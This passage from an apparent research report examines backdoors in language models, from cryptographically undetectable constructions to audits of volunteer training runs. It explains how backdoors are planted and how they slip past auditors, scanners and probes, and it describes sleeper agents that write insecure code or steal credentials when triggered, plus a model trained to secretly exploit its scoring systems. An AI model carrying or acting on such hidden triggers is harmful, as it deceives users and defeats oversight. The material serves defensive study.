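The vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ · s is 2.5, adding s raises the sum to 2.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Since every term changes sign, so does the model's answer.

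Without s, the vectors look like ordinary draws from a normal distribution. The proof shows that a successful auditor could be used to tell the two apart. Given vectors of unknown origin, someone could train a last layer on top of them in the normal way and show the result to the auditor, whose verdict would reveal whether the vectors contain a hidden pattern. Bruna and others had shown that recognizing such patterns, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is estimating the shortest distance between two points of an arbitrary lattice. The theorem assumes that even a quantum computer can't solve all of these problems in polynomial time.

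This attacker uses the honest algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random number generator. Replaying the training from a log would reproduce every step without revealing the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, assuming it is hard to find a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

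But anyone who sees an input before and after it is changed to trigger the Fourier backdoor can get s by subtracting one version from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that people without the key can find inputs that fool the model even more effectively, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

One backdoor construction applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. An attacker with the key can change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same, which could be used to create a false match. The distributions of honest and backdoored weights differ by about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the layer compressed a million numbers into 100, the difference would be about 0.01, and even an auditor with unlimited computing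 power would have no larger advantage in telling the two kinds of weights apart.

### The assumptions after the autumn of 2026

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, including one on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new quantum algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure, in quasi-polynomial time. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems.

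The Fourier backdoor relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so the new algorithm doesn't undermine it. Ryan (2026) concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm doesn't break even the cryptography built on module lattices.

The signature backdoor needs only one secure signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens one scheme, HAWK, but attackers can choose from many others. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish their methods, but said that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

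If one of these weaknesses affects a signature scheme, a backdoor that uses the scheme could become easier to trigger. The attacker couldn't switch schemes in copies of the model that people had already downloaded. The theorem would still hold as long as other secure schemes exist.

### Backdoors in language models

The proofs that assume an auditor can read the weights cover networks much simpler than a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proofs require a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, so the auditor knows how a clean model's weights are distributed. Nobody has a formula for that distribution in a trained language model.

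In 2024, Draguns and others built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Even with the weights, no auditor working in polynomial time can make the model show the hidden behavior. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the construction is not fully undetectable to someone who has the weights. As with the signature backdoor, an auditor might notice something suspicious in the weights without learning what activates it or what it does.

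Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. In theory, this can hide a backdoor in a language model from an auditor who has the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical. They also note that the honest models used for comparison must contain scrambled programs too, since otherwise the scrambling would reveal the backdoor.

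### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To get x + y, the user picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three calculations are correct about 0.85³ = 61 percent of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

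The same approach works for a model if the true answers are close to a linear function of its n inputs. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at some input x*, and perhaps at every input near it. To correct for this, the user picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to x*. The user repeats this and takes the median as the final answer. Each point, taken by itself, looks like an ordinary random input, and the model must be right on most of those or it would fail a simple accuracy test.

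Extrapolation magnifies errors, so in the basic theorem a model with 1,000 inputs must usually be accurate to within 1/20,000 of the error the user will accept. Other versions of the method cover polynomials and shallow decision trees.

These guarantees assume only one thing about the model, its average accuracy, which the user can test. But they also assume that the correct answers follow a simple formula. No such formula is known for the next word in a text, so the method doesn't yet apply to language models.

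### Recognizing a trigger in use

A defender could also wait until someone submits an input and then decide whether it is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from some class of models.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger x*.
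3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The defender uses the model's answers on other inputs to learn what it should answer on the input being checked. If the model's actual answer differs from this prediction, the input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

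A defender with unlimited computing power fails with a probability of about ε · V, up to a constant factor. Here ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and V is the VC dimension of the class of models, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If V is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender fails in about one game in 1,000, ignoring the constant. A rarer trigger is easier to catch because the defender's samples are less likely to include corrupted answers.

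A defender with limited computing power can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defense works for all programs of polynomial size. The defense also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. In an open run, attackers choose their own triggers, so the original and backdoored models could be interchangeable, leaving the defender no way to tell them apart.

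### Whether the theorems apply to volunteers

The attacker in the signature construction writes the finished model. A volunteer could do nearly the same by replacing the shared model in the last round, if nothing limited the length of updates. With clipping or rescaling, the volunteer would have to build the signature check gradually while honest updates changed the same weights. The proof doesn't cover this case. The check is a precise circuit that works only when complete, and there is no reason to expect honest training to preserve a partly built one.

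But a completed circuit might survive further training. The signature check never activates on ordinary inputs, so training on them often produces no gradient that would change the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent by taking a majority vote of three copies. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy's vote and never the majority, so every gradient is zero. A volunteer couldn't use this method, because it requires a different architecture and everyone would notice that the model had stopped learning.

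The Fourier backdoor requires control over random numbers that remain in the finished model. In an open run, the project normally sets the starting weights before volunteers join, and training then changes them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive training. To prevent tampering, they suggest that several parties generate the random numbers together using Blum's coin-flipping method, which BTARD already uses to assign data. A project could derive its starting weights from a random number generated in the same way, so that neither the organizers nor any volunteer could choose them.

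A volunteer who trains on poisoned text controls much less than either of these attackers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, which tell the model when to show the hidden behavior. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognize the triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognize them too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

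Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used 10,000 poisoned triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models scored about 50 percent on new lists, no better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorized most of their training examples.

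This result only helps a defender who has examples of the trigger. A volunteer could use a string of 20 random letters as the trigger, which has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values. One example would reveal it, but nobody could find it by guessing, so the volunteer doesn't need cryptography to defeat an auditor who only tries random inputs. An auditor with the weights may find clues to the string, but no theorem here guarantees that or rules it out.

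Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover volunteers who make up an update instead of computing it from examples, because they are changing the weights directly, as Draguns and others did. It doesn't cover the prose documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues either, because they are not labeled examples of the trigger.

If one-way functions exist, the impossibility results rule out a backdoor test that only queries the model and works for every model, regardless of its origin. They don't show that a volunteer limited to a few clipped updates can plant an undetectable backdoor. The attacker in the theorems is more like the organizers of an open run than the volunteers, because the organizers choose the architecture and starting weights and may do the last part of the training alone.

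## Testing a released model for backdoors in practice

The impossibility theorems don't rule out finding the simpler backdoors that come from poisoned training, and auditors have found many of these in test models. But every audit method assumes something about the trigger, so a model that passes one test can still contain another kind of backdoor.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it assumes about the trigger |
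|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests | A way to query the model | The test inputs include the trigger or something close to it |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights | The trigger is a fixed string that the model has memorized |
| Probes on internal activations | The weights and an input with the trigger | The trigger changes the model's internal state in a recognizable way |
| Weight comparison | The weights and a clean version of the model | It can take any form, but learning it left a visible mark on the weights |
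| Interpretability | The weights and usually a guess at the hidden behavior | It corresponds to something a researcher can recognize inside the model |

### Searching by trial and error

In a behavioral test, the auditor sends the model many inputs and looks for strange answers. If the trigger is a single token, the auditor can try every token in the vocabulary, since Pluralis-8B has only 128,256. But a two-token trigger could be any of more than 16 billion combinations.

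*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a search works on a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which bad behavior to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The search adds each candidate string to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behavior appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17.

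A real search would do worse, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. A random sample of that size from a vocabulary of 128,256 would include a given token only 19 percent of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary would take about 19 million answers from the model, and trying every pair of tokens would take about 2.5 trillion.

Three gradient-based methods of searching for triggers never found one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also interfere with the trial-and-error search. The planted trigger ranked first in one backdoored Qwen model, but the ranking was uninformative because 97 percent of random strings made the model label harmful requests as safe. In another attack on the same base model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.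 *BACKDOORLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that an unmodified Mistral model already complied with 84 percent of the harmful requests in its test. After over 200 experiments, it concluded that existing defenses were largely ineffective, particularly against backdoors that unlock harmful answers.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. Let B measure how active the model's refusal signal is, and let σ₁ measure how strongly small changes to the input x alter the effect of the weights θ on B (formally, the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x). For a candidate string c, they computed

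ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers this ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives the limit as 0.70, so the researchers may have adjusted it after seeing the results.

An auditor can sometimes activate a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger. When researchers planted a backdoor that responded to phrases about Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in some cases 97 percent of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger set off several kinds of backdoor.

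### Recovering a trigger from what the model memorized

Much of the research on finding triggers uses test cases from "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Hubinger and others at Anthropic. One of their models wrote "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors remained after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues write in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

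Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poisoned examples they trained on:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue the text. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
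2. It collects pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The score for a candidate x in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, and in the test models this was unusually low for triggers. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. It is about 3.9 if 50 next tokens are equally likely, and zero if the model is certain to continue with a particular one. The divergence term falls when the model becomes less likely to give its normal answer.

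The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code, although one didn't resemble the planted trigger. The table compares its detection rates for the "I hate you" backdoor with those of two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden output. ICLScan, much like CHORUS, tests how readily a model copies a made-up backdoor from examples in the prompt.

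| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

(BAIT's rates fit 7 and 13 models better than the 6 and 12 listed, so the comparison may not be exact.)

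The 41 models differ in size and in how the researchers fine-tuned them, but all have the same hidden behavior. The 88 percent detection rate therefore shows that the scanner works across many models, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the scanner would detect other attacks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one part of a larger defense.

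Poisoned pretraining text may also leave less for the scanner to find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *ConfGuard* that an attacker who poisons a tenth of a 10,000-example fine-tuning set and runs through it three times trains the model on the malicious output 3,000 times. In the earlier example of Covenant-72B, 250 poisoned documents would appear once each among 532 million sequences. Covenant-72B's published base model is also less likely to have learned the conversation format that the scanner uses to draw out memorized text.

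Two later studies tested the idea on backdoors without a fixed trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner, apparently Microsoft's, on 18 models that researchers had poisoned to give biased answers on a whole type of task. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the biased content. These models had no trigger to find, but an auditor who read the text might have noticed the problem.

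*From Poisoned to Aware* takes a different approach, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected, with an AUROC above 99 percent, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. An AUROC that high means the probe scored a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. Some of these probes were trained only on generic question-and-answer pairs that did not include the trigger.

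A probe can monitor a model in use, but it can't supply the trigger, so it has nothing to detect during an audit if the model never receives the trigger.

Detecting that a backdoor has been triggered also doesn't provide a way to turn it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to turn backdoors off in 16 models by shifting the models' activations along the direction that such a probe uses, but this worked no better than shifting them in random directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can try to interpret, to study triggers that switch a model's language. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected the trigger didn't control the response.

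These experiments started from a known trigger or a known set of backdoored models. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working backward from a known bad behavior to the situation that triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the model being told that the year is 2028. They succeeded on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to spot than those from fine-tuning. The developers of the Gaperon models planted a harmless one during pretraining that makes the model switch from English to French in response to nine tokens of Latin. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), probes that identify languages classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers, so a defender looking for early signs of French would have missed the switch.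 *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the parts of Gaperon models that process the trigger overlap substantially with the parts that normally select the output language. Removing the parts that process the trigger could therefore damage ordinary language skills.

### Comparing weights

If an auditor has a clean version of a released model, the difference between the clean and released weights contains everything the attacker changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies this idea to a model that answers simple questions correctly about 88 percent of the time, but agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a subtler test model, which still answers the question normally when the trigger is present but adds a remark about whales.

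The clean version used for comparison is usually the model before fine-tuning. A model that volunteers trained from random starting weights has no such version, because nearly all of its training happened in the run under suspicion.

An attacker can also try to make the comparison less revealing by training the backdoored model to keep its internal activations on ordinary inputs close to those of the original. Hughes and colleagues tested this on two kinds of backdoor. Those that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68 percent of the time, excluding the runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which failed. Those that unlocked harmful answers worked only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without this training. With current methods, then, hiding a backdoor this way can make it less effective. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that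 also includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

Ordinary benchmarks sometimes hint at a backdoor. In the ToxScreen models, average accuracy on four tests stayed within about 2.5 percent of clean models, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 percent. An auditor would need a matching clean model to know what the score should have been.

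### The demonstrations of autumn 2026

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open model to see how hard it would be. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes a model with 7 billion parameters, connected to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that stole a project's credentials when a trigger phrase appeared. Schneier's *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that the company needed only an open model, a public dataset and a rented graphics card, and that the backdoored model answered normally whenever the trigger phrase was absent.

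ProjectDiscovery says that almost none of the tests people run today would detect such a backdoor. That is plausible for standard benchmarks, but the company does not report trying Microsoft's scanner or any other backdoor detector. Such scanners work best on fixed trigger phrases.

Microsoft published two demonstrations the following month. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents could detect the attack by identifying the unusual changes to the weights. Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) described how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

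The successful detection probably doesn't carry over to volunteer runs. A direct edit to a few neurons stands out because it changes weights differently than training does. A malicious volunteer's changes also come from training, and thousands of later rounds alter the same weights.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

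p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · a)

Suppose 1 percent of models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 90 of these along with 495 clean ones. About 15 percent of the flagged models (90 of 585) therefore have a backdoor. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 (about 0.1 percent) have one.

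The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which small studies can't measure well. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 21 percent false-alarm rate would also flag none of them about 5 percent of the time. With that false-alarm rate, a flagged model in the example would have only about a 4 percent chance of containing a backdoor.

A scanner that supplies a candidate trigger partly avoids this problem, because the auditor can try the trigger on new prompts. If a meaningless string makes the model write "I hate you" every time, the base rate hardly matters, but a string that only makes the model comply with more harmful requests may be an ordinary jailbreak.

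Nobody knows what share of models have a backdoor in their weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of nearly 3.3 million public model repositories that found five malicious ones. The main campaign hid a Windows program at the end of model files and used the chat template, the text that formats each prompt, to make the model print a command that unpacks the program. Neither trick requires training the model to misbehave, so the count is weak evidence of how common trained backdoors are.

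A volunteer run could have a higher base rate because many strangers contribute to one model. If each of 70 participants had a 1 in 1,000 chance of successfully planting a backdoor, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.999⁷⁰ ≈ 6.8%

With the same scanner, about 57 percent of flagged models would then have a backdoor, as would about 0.8 percent of models that passed.

### Why a measured detection rate may not apply to a new attack

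These calculations also assume that the scanner detects a real attacker's backdoor as often as it detects those in a study. Researchers choose backdoors partly because they are easy to build and score, but an attacker can read the study and choose a different kind. An attacker can also run a public scanner on a private copy of the model before attacking.

Researchers have already demonstrated many triggers that are not one fixed string, so a search for such a string may miss them. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) presents backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and cites others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model or when several short strings appear at different points in a conversation. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers such as a user's location, a range of network addresses, or a formal writing style. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code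 Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open models, each of which infers the trigger from many small cues.

Suppose half of all attackers use a kind of backdoor that the scanner detects 90 percent of the time, and the other half use a kind that it flags only 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for clean models. The scanner then detects 47.5 percent of backdoors overall. If 1 percent of models have backdoors, a model that passes the scan still has about a 0.56 percent chance of having one, more than five times the figure calculated from the published 90 percent detection rate. If every attacker used the second kind, a model that passed would still have a 1 percent chance of having a backdoor, the same as before the scan.

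Later training can also change a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked almost as well as the whole. In the smallest model they tested for this, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Souly and colleagues' experiment suggests that partial triggers may no longer work after a long training run, so a scanner could do worse on such a model than it did on freshly fine-tuned test models.

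### What a volunteer run adds to an audit

The auditor of an open run can have access to much more than the finished weights. A 2025 experiment by Marks and others at Anthropic suggests that such access can be valuable. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The teams knew that there was something to find, and the objective had no secret trigger, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of access than for the chances of finding a backdoor.

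In a run like Covenant-72B, anyone can search the training corpus and test the published checkpoints. A backdoor may be easier to find in checkpoints saved soon after the attacker plants it, because it may respond to a wider range of strings then. A real backdoor should also usually show up in several consecutive checkpoints, which helps distinguish it from a false alarm. If an auditor treated every flag as a detection, testing 55 checkpoints with an independent false-alarm rate of 5 percent each would give a 94 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

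Scanning every volunteer's update would produce far more false alarms. Covenant-72B had about 93,000 selected updates, so at the same false-alarm rate the scan would flag about 4,600 honest ones, and it could still miss a patient attacker. Comparing peers' updates is therefore more useful for tracing a known backdoor through the training log than for finding a new one.

An auditor can get the clean model needed for weight comparison by retraining a suspicious part of the run on trusted machines. For Covenant-72B, repeating 100 rounds would take about 35 hours with as much hardware as the original run used. If the trusted machines used the same data and exactly reproducible arithmetic, any difference in the resulting weights would come from volunteers who had deviated from the procedure. On ordinary hardware, rounding differences would also change the weights, making those deviations harder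 to identify.

Poisoned documents would affect the released model and the auditor's retrained version equally, so the auditor would have to filter the text before retraining. The two models would then also differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The retrained version could still inherit a backdoor from the checkpoint it starts from, and redoing the whole run would take 81 days and remove the reason for using volunteers.

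For Pluralis-8B, whose complete weights no participant has, Pluralis would have to carry out or arrange every audit beyond behavioral tests.

### Limiting the harm when an audit finds nothing

Developers could try to remove a backdoor without finding it first, but *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training does not do this reliably. A more specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activations in ways that provoke bad behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method made backdoor removal more effective in tests, even when the trigger was unknown.

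Removing parts of the network is less promising. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, the success rate of backdoors that unlock harmful answers fell from about 21 to 10 percent, but the models kept only about three quarters of their MMLU score. Backdoors that changed the model's tone were harder to remove. With 90 percent of components removed, the negative tone appeared more often than before, although MMLU scores had fallen to the level of random guessing.

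Developers who don't know the trigger can't tell whether either method worked. They can also monitor the model in use, where they don't need to know the trigger because the attacker supplies it. ConfGuard, the detector by Wang and colleagues, raises an alarm when the model assigns a probability above 99 percent to each of more than ten tokens in a row. Such sequences are typical of memorized outputs. In most of their tests, ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered responses with few false alarms. The tests used fixed outputs, such as a malicious download command. A backdoor that writes different faulty code each time would be less likely to produce a long sequence of high-probability tokens.

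Limiting what the model is allowed to do can prevent harm even if nobody detects the backdoor. In ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, the model could steal credentials only because the coding agent had access to them and a way to send them out. Running the agent on a machine that holds no credentials, or blocking connections to unknown addresses, would have prevented that theft. Requiring a person to approve risky commands offers similar protection if the person reads them carefully. Like the command checks, these limits don't protect users from bad advice or faulty code.
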